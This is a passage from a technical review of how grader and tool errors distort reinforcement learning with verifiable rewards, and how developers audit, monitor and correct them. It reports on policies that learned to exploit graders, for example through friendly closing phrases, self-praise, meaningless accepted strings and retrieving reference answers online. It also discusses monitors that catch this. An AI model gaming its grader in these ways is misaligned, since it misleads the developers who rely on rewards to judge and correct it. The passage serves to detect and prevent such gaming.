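None of these experiments trained a policy against a grader that searches the web. The factuality methods did, but they didn't vary the search errors to measure their effect. Most of the matches in the table are therefore inferred from similar errors in other graders.

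| Tool error | Kind of error | Likely effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional timeout, scored 0 | Random false negative | Delay | Inference from random flips |
| Outdated page on one topic | Systematic, tied to the prompt | Policy learns the outdated answer | Inference from wrong labels |
| No pages on obscure subjects, and a rule that requires support | Systematic false negative | No progress on those subjects | Inference |
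| Loose numerical tolerance | Exploitable false positive | Plateau or collapse | Tested on sums by Egashira and colleagues |
| Correctly executed reference query that is itself wrong | Systematic, tied to the prompt | Lower final accuracy | Tested on databases by Zhu and Kang |

An error can also change category during training. Timeouts are more likely for slow programs and for long answers with many claims to check, even though they look random. A policy can learn to avoid them by writing less, much as Qwen avoided English. This does no harm if the shorter answers are just as good, but it makes answers worse when the task needs a long one.

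If the grader penalises only contradictions, the policy can invent details about obscure subjects without penalty when the search finds no pages about them. The policy could exploit this error reliably, because a search that finds nothing at one training step will probably find nothing at the next. It has less room to do so when the prompt fixes the subject.

A high overall value of J can conceal consistent errors on a small share of prompts. Suppose the grader is perfect on 95 per cent of prompts but relies on outdated pages for the other 5 per cent, where it rewards the old answer and rejects the new one. J is 1 on the first group and −1 on the second, so the average is 0.9, about the same as for the rule-based checker on MATH-500. If that checker's errors were random, they would slow learning a little. With the outdated pages, the policy would learn most prompts at full speed, but on the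 rest the reward would steadily favour the old answer. The effect should be strongest where the policy learned the old answer in earlier training, because it will then give that answer often and be rewarded each time.

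## Detecting tool errors before and during training

To find consistent errors that affect only a few prompts, a developer has to compare the grader with a trusted check on each prompt separately. The developer can start doing this before training.

### An audit with 16 samples per task

Rajan's audits counted wrong programs that passed their tests, but did not show what happens when a model trains on those tests. Chuyifei Zhang tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, and registered the main analyses and thresholds before collecting the data. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. As the trusted check, Zhang used the roughly 105 extra tests per problem in MBPP+, an extended version of the collection.

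Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang ran every program on the original tests and the extra ones. A task's leakiness is the share of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. If ten of the 16 programs pass the original tests and four of those ten fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 0.4.

Zhang then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks with either the original or the extra tests as the reward, using five random seeds for each. The audit predicted well which tasks would produce false positives. With the original tests as the reward, 45.9 per cent of the rewarded rollouts on the 77 tasks flagged as leaky failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 per cent on the other tasks. Across tasks, the rank correlation between leakiness before training and the share of false positives during training was 0.80 for this model, and 0.81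 and 0.70 for two other small models.

Training on the original tests produced 8.37 points more reward than training on the extra tests. But on problems that neither model had trained on, the model trained on the original tests scored 0.20 points lower, and a deficit of more than 0.75 points is unlikely given the data. The false positives inflated the reward but did little measurable harm to the policy.

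One reason may be that training did not make the false positives more common. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and the share of rewards that went to such programs did not grow over 400 steps. Runs of 800 steps showed no growth either, although for one of the two models the test was too weak to rule out growth. All the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short, so a larger model might still learn to exploit the gaps.

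The false positives were concentrated in a few tasks. Zhang calculates that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives, but did not retrain a model on repaired tests. Some of the repairs would have to be made to the extra tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and found that only 47.6 per cent were clearly wrong. Many of the others had failed because of a faulty extra test, an invalid input or a time limit.

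The audit also missed some leaks. Three tasks, one for each model, had a leakiness of zero, yet more than half of their rewarded rollouts in training were false positives. At most four of the 16 programs for each of these tasks had passed the original tests, and zero failures out of four is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 60 per cent. Rollouts from training later revealed leaks in 74 tasks that had seemed to have none.

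A similar audit of a search-based grader would take more work. Running 105 extra tests takes seconds, but with 16 answers to each of 250 questions, a person or a much more careful search would have to check 4,000 answers.

### Stronger models make less visible mistakes

An audit before training measures the grader's error rates on answers from the untrained policy, and these rates may differ for answers the policy gives later. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and judge each other's solutions without a reference answer. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32 per cent of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but 83 per cent of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. If it accepted 95 per cent of right solutions in both cases, J would fall from 0.63 to 0.12.

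Zhou and colleagues explain that weaker models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A stronger model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution looks sound.

False negatives depended more on the difficulty of the problem. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, and on hard problems their own answer was more often wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judges rejected 0.6 per cent of the correct solutions to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0 per cent of those to the hardest. This could matter more as training goes on, because once a policy solves the easy problems every time, they give no signal and the update depends on the harder problems, where the judge is least reliable.

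The experiment compared different models, rather than one model at different stages of training, and the judges had no tools. A calculator should help a judge catch arithmetic slips, but it would not by itself reveal an overlooked case.

### When a better checker adds little

Accuracy on a fixed set of responses can also overstate how much a better grader will help. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to compare answers with a reference. On their test set, a seven-billion-parameter version was right 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with 65.9 per cent for Math-Verify. Much of this gap came from multiple-choice and classification questions, which Math-Verify handles badly. On mathematics alone, the figures were 96.4 and 86.7 per cent.

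When used as the reward in a training experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, xVerify improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points. They also report that the policies learned to put their answers in a box, which Math-Verify can read. This probably made some of Math-Verify's errors rarer during training, which can't happen on a test set because its responses are fixed. False negatives also tend to slow learning rather than stop it, so removing them may not change the final score much.

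A judge's accuracy before training still helps predict whether the policy will improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with at most 81 per cent accuracy made the policy worse, while those with at least 92 per cent improved it. But they also describe a policy that learned to exploit a reward model which had resisted deliberate attacks.

### What the training record leaves out

Watching the reward is the easiest way to monitor a run, but the reward can rise either because the policy is giving more right answers or because it is giving more wrong answers that the grader accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record is not enough to tell which is happening, even if it contains every prompt, response, reward and weight update.

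The argument compares a situation in which every answer the grader accepts is right with one in which some are wrong. The grader gives the same rewards in both, so training produces the same log. For example, if a grader accepts the name of a town's mayor because of a newspaper article, the log is identical whether or not that person is still in office. An alarm that uses only the log must therefore go off equally often in both situations.

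The proof applies to monitors whose only information about correctness is the grader's verdicts. Someone who knows who the mayor is can spot the error in the same log. In practice, a monitor therefore needs a second source of information about which answers are right.

### Comparing the reward with a trusted score

The most direct source is a trusted check on a sample of the policy's current outputs. Let m be the share of right answers, u the false-positive rate and v the false-negative rate. The average reward is then (1 − v)m + u(1 − m), and it differs from the trusted score m by

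gap = u(1 − m) − vm

Suppose a developer checks 1,000 rollouts early in training and finds 400 right and 600 wrong. The grader rejects 60 of the right ones (15 per cent) and accepts 60 of the wrong ones (10 per cent). The average reward and the trusted score are both 0.40, so the gap between them is zero despite 120 errors. Later, 500 rollouts are right and 500 wrong, and the grader rejects 20 of the right ones (4 per cent) and accepts 150 of the wrong ones (30 per cent). The average reward is now 0.63 and the trusted score is 0.50.

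The gap of 0.13 shows that something has changed, but only the separate error rates show that the grader now accepts a much larger share of wrong answers. The gap can also shrink because the policy gives fewer wrong answers, even if the grader accepts the same share of them. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend reporting a trusted score alongside the reward, and both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

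*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes one way to automate the comparison. Every 20 training steps, the current policy answers a separate set of prompts. The training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the answers against a rubric (a list of criteria). The researchers track the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger judge rejects. A widening gap is the warning sign, since a constant gap may just mean that one judge is stricter. For a tool-using grader, the second judge should also use different evidence, so that one outdated page cannot mislead both.

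Developers can also inspect whole rollouts, including the tool calls. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports regular audits of the policy's attempts for reward hacking. The share of confirmed cases stayed below 2 per cent throughout training, not counting any that the audits missed. The audits for *Occamy-1.0* (2026) also cover what the policy retrieves from outside sources, because policies had been able to find the original dataset and its reference answers in public repositories. Even a trusted check of the final answer would miss this, because the answer would be right.

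### An auditing agent

Reading rollouts by hand is slow, and a change in the policy's behaviour may be visible only when someone compares training steps that are far apart. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent to make these comparisons. To test it, they needed runs where they knew when the hacking had begun.

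In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a judge that scored responses against a rubric and a second judge that added a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature. The feature was a certain set of words, a friendly closing phrase, self-praise or a particular layout. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. The researchers dated the start of reward hacking to the step by which both the gap between the scores with and without the bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had passed a threshold. This happened between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run.

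The agent saw the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It could read samples from any step and compute its own statistics in Python. In successful cases, it compared early and late responses, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, and narrowed down when the change began.

| Monitor | Runs flagged | Total error in dating the start | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
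| Auditing agent (Qwen3.5-plus) | 6 of 6 | 120 steps | $0.05 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 6 of 6 | 269 steps | $1.54 |
| Fixed monitor, three samples at each of 16 steps | 3 of 6 | 217 steps in the three runs flagged | $0.003 |

The fixed monitor used the same language model as the auditing agent but judged each step separately. It still missed three runs when it was also given the scores.

The agent was better at finding when the behaviour had changed than at naming the cause. In one run, the bonus rewarded a closing phrase, but the agent reported that the responses were getting longer, even though it cited the phrase as evidence. An early version with another language model compared only the first and last steps of a run, and dated the start of hacking to step 631 instead of 116.

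Wang and colleagues tested the agent only on the six runs with hacking, so the results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm. The judges also had no search engine or calculator. Self-praise and stock phrases are visible in the text, whereas an answer based on an outdated article can look like a correct one. To check a tool-using grader, such an agent would need access to the tool calls and independent evidence.

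### A procedure for tool-using graders

These methods suggest a procedure that can also help trace an error to a particular part of the grader. None of the studies tested the whole procedure.

1. Log every call. The log should contain the query or code, the raw result, the text that the grader actually received, the verdict and the time. It should also record the version and settings of each tool, since two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on half of the rewritten answers in Xin's audit.

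2. Count failures separately from wrong answers. Timeouts, crashes, empty searches and malformed queries each need their own count, even if they all lead to a reward of 0. It helps to break these counts down by topic and length of response, since long answers may time out more often.

3. Replay saved results. The developer grades old responses again with the stored results, and then once more with fresh calls. Suppose the replay changes 40 of 1,000 verdicts and the fresh calls change 110. The grader's own inconsistency then probably accounts for about 40 of these changes, and changes in the tool's results for the other 70.

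4. Score the same outputs with another tool, such as a different search engine or algebra library. A disagreement does not show which tool is wrong, but it identifies responses that deserve a trusted check. The effect can be large. The measured precision of the same biographies fell by more than half when Amatya and colleagues replaced web results with Wikipedia articles.

5. Substitute false results, as Li and colleagues did with the weather report for Themis. The share of verdicts that change shows how closely the grader follows its tool. The test should include false results that support wrong answers as well as false results that contradict right ones, because a grader may be more easily misled in one direction.

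6. Run a trusted check on a random sample of current outputs, and calculate the false-positive and false-negative rates separately.

| Step | Can catch | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Badly worded queries, shortened results, a jump in rewards after a software update | Wrong results that look normal |
| Failure counts | Outages, crashes, searches that find nothing | Wrong results from successful calls |
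| Replay | Verdicts that vary although the evidence is the same | Mistakes that the grader makes every time |
| Second tool | An outdated index or a parsing fault in one tool | A false page that both tools return |
| False results | A grader that believes anything, or one that ignores its tool | How often the tool is wrong in practice |
| Trusted check | Errors of any kind, including those that two tools share | Rare errors, and errors in the trusted check itself |

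### How many responses to check

The sample for the trusted check has to be large enough to give a useful estimate. If the true false-positive rate is p, the number of wrong responses needed to estimate it to within d, with 95 per cent confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a rate of 5 per cent and a margin of two percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0004, or about 456. Only wrong responses count towards n, so if 30 per cent of the policy's outputs are wrong, the developer has to check about 1,520 outputs to find 456 wrong ones. If the policy improves until only 10 per cent are wrong, the developer has to check about 4,560. The same formula applies to false negatives, for which only right responses count.

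The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, so the developer should take one rollout per prompt. If the developer instead used whole groups of eight wrong answers, and the errors were as closely correlated as Xin found, they would need 4.7 times as many wrong responses, or about 2,150.

An overall estimate can also miss an error that affects a single topic. If a topic makes up 5 per cent of the wrong responses, a random sample of 456 wrong responses will contain only about 23 on that topic. A developer who suspects errors on a particular topic needs a separate sample for it.

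Comparing two tools first can make the checks more efficient. Suppose the tools disagree on 500 of 10,000 outputs. The developer could check 250 of those and 250 of the other 9,500. To estimate the overall error rates, the developer would count each checked disagreement as two outputs and each checked agreement as 38. Checking outputs where the tools agree is still necessary because only these checks can reveal errors common to both tools.

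Mistakes in the trusted check matter more as the policy improves. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right, and the trusted check correctly labels all 100 wrong answers but also labels 2 per cent of the right ones as wrong. It then reports 118 wrong answers, 18 of which are actually right. A perfect grader would accept those 18, so it would appear to have a false-positive rate of 15 per cent. A larger sample would not correct this, so someone has to read the cases where the grader and the trusted check disagree, as Zhang did with the 2,821 programs.

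## Isolating and correcting tool errors

A timeout, an outdated page and a fraction that the checker can't parse may all produce the same wrong reward, but they need different repairs. The simplest repairs exclude doubtful rewards from the update, while more ambitious ones estimate what the reward should have been.

### Retrying, then recording no verdict

A failed call often succeeds on the second attempt. If a search engine times out on 5 per cent of calls, independently each time, one retry leaves 0.25 per cent of calls without a result and a second leaves about 0.01 per cent. This adds roughly one extra call in twenty. Retries don't help while the cause persists, as with a malformed query, a full disk or an hour-long outage.

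If the retries also fail, the grader has produced no evidence about the answer, so the accurate record is "no verdict". Suppose four of eight rollouts are right, and the grader times out on two of those four. The table compares two ways to handle the timeouts.

| Rollouts | Timeouts count as 0 | Timeouts left out |
|---|---|---|
| Two right, with a verdict | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Two right, timed out | −0.58 | no update |
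| Four wrong | −0.58 | −0.71 |

When timeouts receive a reward of zero, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, and the update penalizes two right answers as much as the wrong ones. Excluding the timeouts leaves six rewards with a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47.

The software also has to leave the timeouts out of the mean and standard deviation. If it counted them as zeros and dropped their advantages only afterwards, the other six advantages would add up to +1.15 instead of zero.

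### When missing verdicts are not random

Excluding a timed-out rollout is fair only if the timeout has nothing to do with the quality of the answer. Suppose instead that two of the four wrong rollouts are programs stuck in an endless loop. If they are scored 0, they get an advantage of −1, like the other wrong answers. If they are excluded, they get no update, and the other two wrong rollouts get −1.41. Endless loops then become more common relative to other mistakes because training doesn't penalize them. A developer can separate the cases by rerunning such programs on an idle machine with a generous time limit. A program that still doesn't finish should score 0 if the task required it to finish.

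Long answers raise a similar problem for graders that search. If the search for each claim fails 1 per cent of the time even after retries, a response with five claims will lack at least one verdict 5 per cent of the time, and a response with forty claims 33 per cent of the time. Dropping every incomplete response would therefore discard a third of the forty-claim responses. If one search fails, dropping only that claim and scoring the other 39 wastes less, but a rule that penalises only contradictions would then treat the unchecked claim as if it were supported.

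The closest experimental evidence concerns responses that reach the length limit before giving an answer. Gupta and Joshi report that penalizing these responses acts like noise in the reward. Leaving them out helps when the limit is short but not when it is long, possibly because a short limit cuts off many good responses, while those that exceed a long limit have more often gone wrong.

Some checkers can already return a third verdict besides correct and incorrect. In Xin's study of errors within groups, a checker that reads plain numbers returns "inapplicable" for percentages, intervals and sets. It agreed with human labels on 98.2 per cent of the answers it covered, but it covered only 30.9 per cent of the 5,556 labelled answers. A strict text comparison covered all of them and agreed on 75.9 per cent. Xin also built a router that picks the best checker for each form of answer. It covered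 55.6 per cent of the answers and agreed with the human labels on 97.1 per cent of those. That agreement rate is optimistic because Xin used the same labels to choose the checkers and test the router.

### Saved search results

A developer can also collect the grader's web pages before training and never search again. A search outage can then interrupt only the collection. The grader uses the same evidence for all eight rollouts in a group, so a right answer can't score lower than an identical one because the search engine returned different pages. The developer can also use the saved pages to reproduce a suspicious verdict weeks later.

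The drawback is that the information goes out of date. If 1 per cent of the facts behind the prompts change each month, about 6 per cent are out of date after six months, and the resulting errors do not average out.

Two measures should limit the damage. The first is to put a date in the prompt. The answer to "Who was mayor in March 2026?" never changes, so a page saved in that month stays correct. The second is to give saved pages an expiry date that depends on the topic, since pages about officeholders and software versions need frequent refreshing and pages about birthdays need none. The refresh should happen between passes through the data, so that all responses in a group are graded with the same pages. To choose the interval, a developer can grade a sample of old responses with new pages and count how many verdicts change.

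If a rollout mentions facts that the saved pages don't cover, the grader could run a live search and save the result for the rest of the group.

No controlled comparison shows how much these choices matter, since both search-based rewards in the Binary RAR experiments used saved pages.

### A small model for the rejections

Rule-based checkers for mathematics err mostly by rejecting correct answers, so a second check is most useful on the answers they reject. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to do this. It reads the problem, the reference answer and the policy's final answer, and outputs "True" or "False". The training software calls it only after the rules have rejected an answer, and "True" changes the reward from 0 to 1.

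Whether this helps depends on how many wrong answers the small model lets through. Let u and v be the false-positive and false-negative rates of the rules. Suppose the second model rescues a share a of the right answers that the rules rejected, and accepts a share b of the wrong answers that they rejected. The change in J is then

va − (1 − u)b

If the rules reject 20 per cent of right answers (v), u is zero and a is 90 per cent, the second check helps as long as b is below 18 per cent. If v is only 5 per cent, with u and a unchanged, the limit falls to 4.5 per cent.

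Xu and colleagues trained two policies with and without TinyV, which added 6 per cent to the training time.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | With TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

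Much of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues selected because their answers are hard to check. Without it, the average gain is 0.2 points for the first policy and 1.6 for the second. Xu and colleagues also trained the policies on 5,000 questions for which the rule-based checker was known to reject correct answers, so TinyV had more errors to correct than usual. But the same kind of checker graded the other three tests, and it may have rejected some correct answers and made the measured gain too small.

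Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported, so the value of b is unknown. The rate could also rise during training, as it did for Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned checker when a policy learned to produce wrong answers that the checker accepted.

The same experiments suggest that leaving out the difficult cases can hurt performance. Xu and colleagues also trained both policies, with the rules alone, on 5,000 questions with simple answers. Those policies scored lowest on HardVerify-Math, at 53.0 and 55.8 per cent. The two sets of questions differ in other ways, but a policy that is never rewarded for complicated answers is unlikely to improve much at them.

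### Two graders, one source

A second grader can also guard against false positives if the reward requires both to accept. Budianu and Bejar work with this idea in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a student project on noisy rewards. If the two graders err independently and accept wrong answers with probabilities p and q, the combined false-positive rate is p × q. Two such graders that each accept 10 per cent of wrong answers would together accept 1 per cent.

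However, right answers now have to pass both graders. If each grader also rejects 10 per cent of right answers, the pair rejects 19 per cent, and J stays at 0.80. Recording no verdict when the two disagree works better. The table shows the result for two graders each wrong 10 per cent of the time.

| Evidence of the two graders | Rollouts with a verdict | Wrong verdicts among these | J |
|---|---|---|---|
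| Always independent | 82% | 1.2% | 0.98 |
| The same half the time | 91% | 6.0% | 0.88 |
| Always the same | 100% | 10.0% | 0.80 |

If two graders rely on the same evidence, they never disagree, and the second adds nothing. Two language models that read the same Google results are close to this case. Even without a shared search engine, models tend to fail on the same items. Xin cites a finding that a panel of nine judges carries about as much information as two independent votes. Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap. A second grader for the mayor example therefore needs another source, such as the town's website.

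Every extra check takes resources, so it makes sense to check where a mistake would have the most effect. In GRPO, a single accepted rollout among eight gets an advantage of +2.65. MaxRL, the training method that Budianu and Bejar study, weights successes by (N − K)/K, where K of N rollouts succeed, so a single success among eight gets a weight of 7. If that success is a false positive on a hard problem, it dominates the group.

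### A poor verifier as a weighted vote

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, got useful results from a verifier that was usually wrong when it approved an answer. They start from a method that needs no reference answers. The policy answers each question 64 times, the most common answer becomes the label, and rollouts that match it receive a reward of 1. Many rewards can be correct even when the label is wrong, because wrong answers are often scattered and few of them match the label. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37 per cent of the labels were right at the start of training, but 92 per cent of the rewards were. The method fails when many rollouts share the same wrong answer, which then becomes the label and grows more common with each update.

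Liao and colleagues add a language model that turns the calculations in each rollout into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, that rollout counts as several votes, with five working best. Only 25 to 39 per cent of the matching rollouts were correct, depending on the policy.

Such a verifier can still help. In a hypothetical example, 12 of 64 rollouts give the right answer, 16 share one wrong answer, and the rest are scattered among other wrong answers. Without the verifier, the common wrong answer wins the vote by 16 to 12. The verifier passes half of the right rollouts and a fifth of the wrong ones, so only 37 per cent of those it passes are right. If each rollout it passes counts as five votes and each of the others as one, the right answer gets 36 votes on average and the common wrong answer gets 29.

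Discarding all the rollouts that fail the check did worse than this weighting. Suppose 30 rollouts are right, but the verifier can't translate the problem into code and passes only one rollout, which is wrong. Discarding the rest makes the wrong answer the label. With weighting, the rollout that passed counts as five votes, so the right answer still wins by 30 to 5.

The method beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons of models and tests, by 0.6 to 5.0 points. The largest gain was on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, where Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8 to 20.8 per cent. The same verifier without code execution reached 18.3 per cent, so the tool accounts for about half of that gain. With 64 rollouts per question, the checks made training 26 per cent slower. But a run with checks and only 16 rollouts took 61 per cent less time than plain voting with 64, and still scored 20.0 per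 cent.

On logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, majority voting lowered accuracy from 52.1 to 48.6 per cent, whereas accuracy reached 78.5 per cent when a constraint solver checked the answers. The verifier still needs a minimum of competence, since one with half a billion parameters made the labels less stable than they were with voting alone.

Liao and colleagues also moved the tool to the policy, letting it run code, and took a majority vote over the results. This did worse than training without tools. They suggest that the vote then mixes reasoning errors with tool-use errors.

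They name retrieval as a possible extension, but the method would have more trouble with search errors. If an old article lists the previous mayor, the verifier will pass every rollout that names him, and each will get five votes. Weighting protects against errors scattered across the rollouts, but a few purchased labels may help more when the rollouts share an error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which labels for 20 per cent of the problems prevented a collapse, provided the researchers chose the problems deliberately instead of at random.

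### Using only the verdicts that deserve trust

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with graders that are nearly always right when they reject an answer but also accept many wrong answers. Training on rejections alone makes rejected answers less likely without directly reinforcing accepted answers, including the wrong ones.

How much a model can learn from such training depends on the share of wrong answers the grader catches. Public tests caught 82 to 91 per cent of wrong programs, and rule checks caught 35 to 56 per cent of wrong answers to logic puzzles. A language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9 to 13 per cent of the wrong ones.

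Search-based graders can be more reliable when they accept answers or when they reject them. When people reviewed VeriScore's verdicts, they agreed with its acceptances much more often than its rejections, so training on the rejections would use its less reliable verdicts. A grader that rejects an answer only when a page contradicts it seems better suited to such training, at least while its pages are up to date.

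### Subtracting the errors

All the remedies so far change individual verdicts. If the errors are random, a developer can instead leave them in place and correct for their average effect. The corrected reward is

r̂ = (r − u) / J

With a false-positive rate u of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, J is 0.7. A reward of 1 becomes 0.9/0.7 = 1.286, and a reward of 0 becomes −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. A wrong response gets 1.286 with probability 0.1 and −0.143 with probability 0.9, which averages 0. A right response gets 1.286 with probability 0.8 and −0.143 with probability 0.2, which averages 1. Each reward may still be wrong, but the errors cancel on average.

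Natarajan and colleagues developed the idea in 2013 for classifiers trained on wrong labels, and Wang, Liu and Li applied it to reinforcement learning in 2020. The corrected rewards vary widely when J is small. With error rates of 0.4 and 0.5, for example, J is 0.1 and the rewards become 6 and −4.

GRPO cancels the correction completely if the software applies it before the usual normalisation. The corrected reward has the form ar + c, with a = 1/J and c = −u/J. The group's mean then becomes am + c and its standard deviation becomes as, so

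(ar + c − am − c) / (as) = (r − m) / s

This is the same advantage the rollout had before the correction. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes the divisor. It subtracts the group's mean as usual but divides by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation, computed from the variance of the corrected rewards minus the variance that grading errors added. With four of eight rollouts accepted and the rates above, the corrected mean is 0.57, the estimated true standard deviation is about 0.49, and the advantages become roughly ±1.44 instead of ±1.

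Their experiments compare the two divisors on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Qwen3-0.6B as the policy.

| Source of the reward | No correction | Correction, usual divisor | Correction, new divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grades with injected errors | 75.7% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Llama-based reward model | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath reward model | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

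The drop from 76.5 to 72.8 per cent probably reflects chance variation between runs, because El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the first two columns come from identical advantages. They nevertheless read the drop as evidence that a partial correction does harm. The variation is larger than the gains of 2.2 to 2.8 points in the last column.

The evidence is stronger for Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The correction helped in all 22 comparisons with this variant. The largest gain with an actual reward model was for Llama-3.2-1B, which rose from 52.5 to 59.2 per cent. For programming, with a reward model that accepted 53 per cent of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

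In that variant, subtracting the mean removes u, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, or 1.43 in the example. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so the multiplier was the same for every prompt. The correction therefore strengthened the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model, and a smaller penalty might have had much the same effect. This could explain why Llama-3.2-1B scored 71.0 per cent with injected errors and the correction, but only 65.7 per cent with perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a form of regularisation.

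Separate rates for different kinds of prompts would help more, because they would strengthen the signal where the grader is weak without changing it elsewhere. El Mansouri and colleagues leave this to future work.

Sampling more rollouts is no substitute for correcting errors. The theory in *Rate or Fate?* suggests that extra compute could make up for random errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this by varying the number of rollouts per prompt for two small Qwen models on GSM8K. The gap in accuracy, however, persisted even with much more compute.

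### Where the error rates come from

El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20 per cent of the training problems, about 1,494, to estimate the rates. They left half of the correct answers unchanged and corrupted the other half by changing numbers or, in programs, adding bugs. By their bound, the estimate of J can be off by about a fifth with this many examples. A bigger concern is that altered numbers may be easier to spot than the policy's own mistakes, which would make the estimated false-positive rate too low. The estimate also stays fixed while the policy changes.

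Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The "backward" correction, like the formula above, gives an unbiased reward, and it requires both error rates. The "forward" correction requires only the false-negative rate v.

A simple set of weights shows how knowing only the false-negative rate, v, can be enough. An accepted rollout gets a weight of v and a rejected one gets v − 1, which are +0.2 and −0.8 in the example. A right response then averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. On average, the update pushes down only the wrong responses, and the right ones become more likely because probabilities add up to one. The false-positive rate affects only the size of the push. These weights are the reward minus a constant, so subtracting the group's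 mean afterwards would cancel this correction too. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues apply their corrections after the normalisation.

Cai and colleagues track the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10 per cent of the rejected answers to a small language model. Suppose a checker accepts 600 of 1,000 answers and rejects 400. The small model rechecks 40 of the rejected answers and finds ten to be right, which implies that about 100 were wrongly rejected in total. If all 600 accepted answers are right, the false-negative rate is 100/700, or 14 per cent. TinyV would recheck all 400 rejected answers and correct individual rewards, whereas Cai and colleagues' method rechecks a tenth as many and corrects only the average reward.

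The forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker was deliberately set to reject correct answers in certain formats. With the errors that real checkers make, the corrections scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a rule-based reward.

### Where corrections fail

A correction for random errors increases the effect of labels that are consistently wrong. The grader described earlier has an average J of 0.9 and relies on outdated pages for 5 per cent of prompts. The correction divides every advantage by 0.9, which makes it about 1.11 times as large, including the advantages on the affected prompts, which have the wrong sign. To reverse those, the developer would have to know which prompts are affected, and could then replace the outdated pages instead.

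Zhu and Kang tested Cai and colleagues' forward correction on labels taken from the model's own mistakes. Half of the labels were wrong, and they gave the correction the true error rate, which no developer would have in practice. The correction and four other GRPO variants did no better than ordinary GRPO. Those four change how the software limits large updates, which groups it discards or how it scales the advantages. All five methods scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct labels.

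The result was similar for human errors in database queries. Models trained with the forward correction on the faulty queries scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on the repaired queries. GPT-OSS-120B did significantly worse with the correction than without it.

The formula should also fail when the policy can exploit an error. Suppose a developer measures a false-positive rate of 2 per cent before training, and the policy then learns a phrase that the grader always accepts. The true rate rises towards 100 per cent and J falls towards zero, but the software still divides by the old value of J. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method on this kind of error.

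### Closing an exploit

The main options for exploitable errors are to remove the weakness or to limit how often the weak grader decides. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that accepted certain meaningless strings. Its developers searched for such strings and fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, this cut the average number of false positives from 655 to 42 and prevented all the collapses that false positives had caused. But a new search found strings that the fine-tuned judge accepted 9 to 31 per cent of the time.

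Repairing the environment can be cheap. In one cited project, an automatic procedure fixed nine of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. In another, stricter graders for tool-using agents reduced the rate of successful exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent without lowering the share of tasks agents solved. Most of this work tested finished models, so it doesn't show whether a policy in training would find new exploits.

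A weak grader also does less damage when it is rarely used. Policies have learned to exploit models that score reasoning steps when those scores served as the reward. Gupta and Joshi report no such exploitation when the model scored only groups in which every rollout had failed the ordinary check. Regular use of a trusted check also limits the damage, but the check must run very often if the exploit is strong.

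### Which remedy for which error

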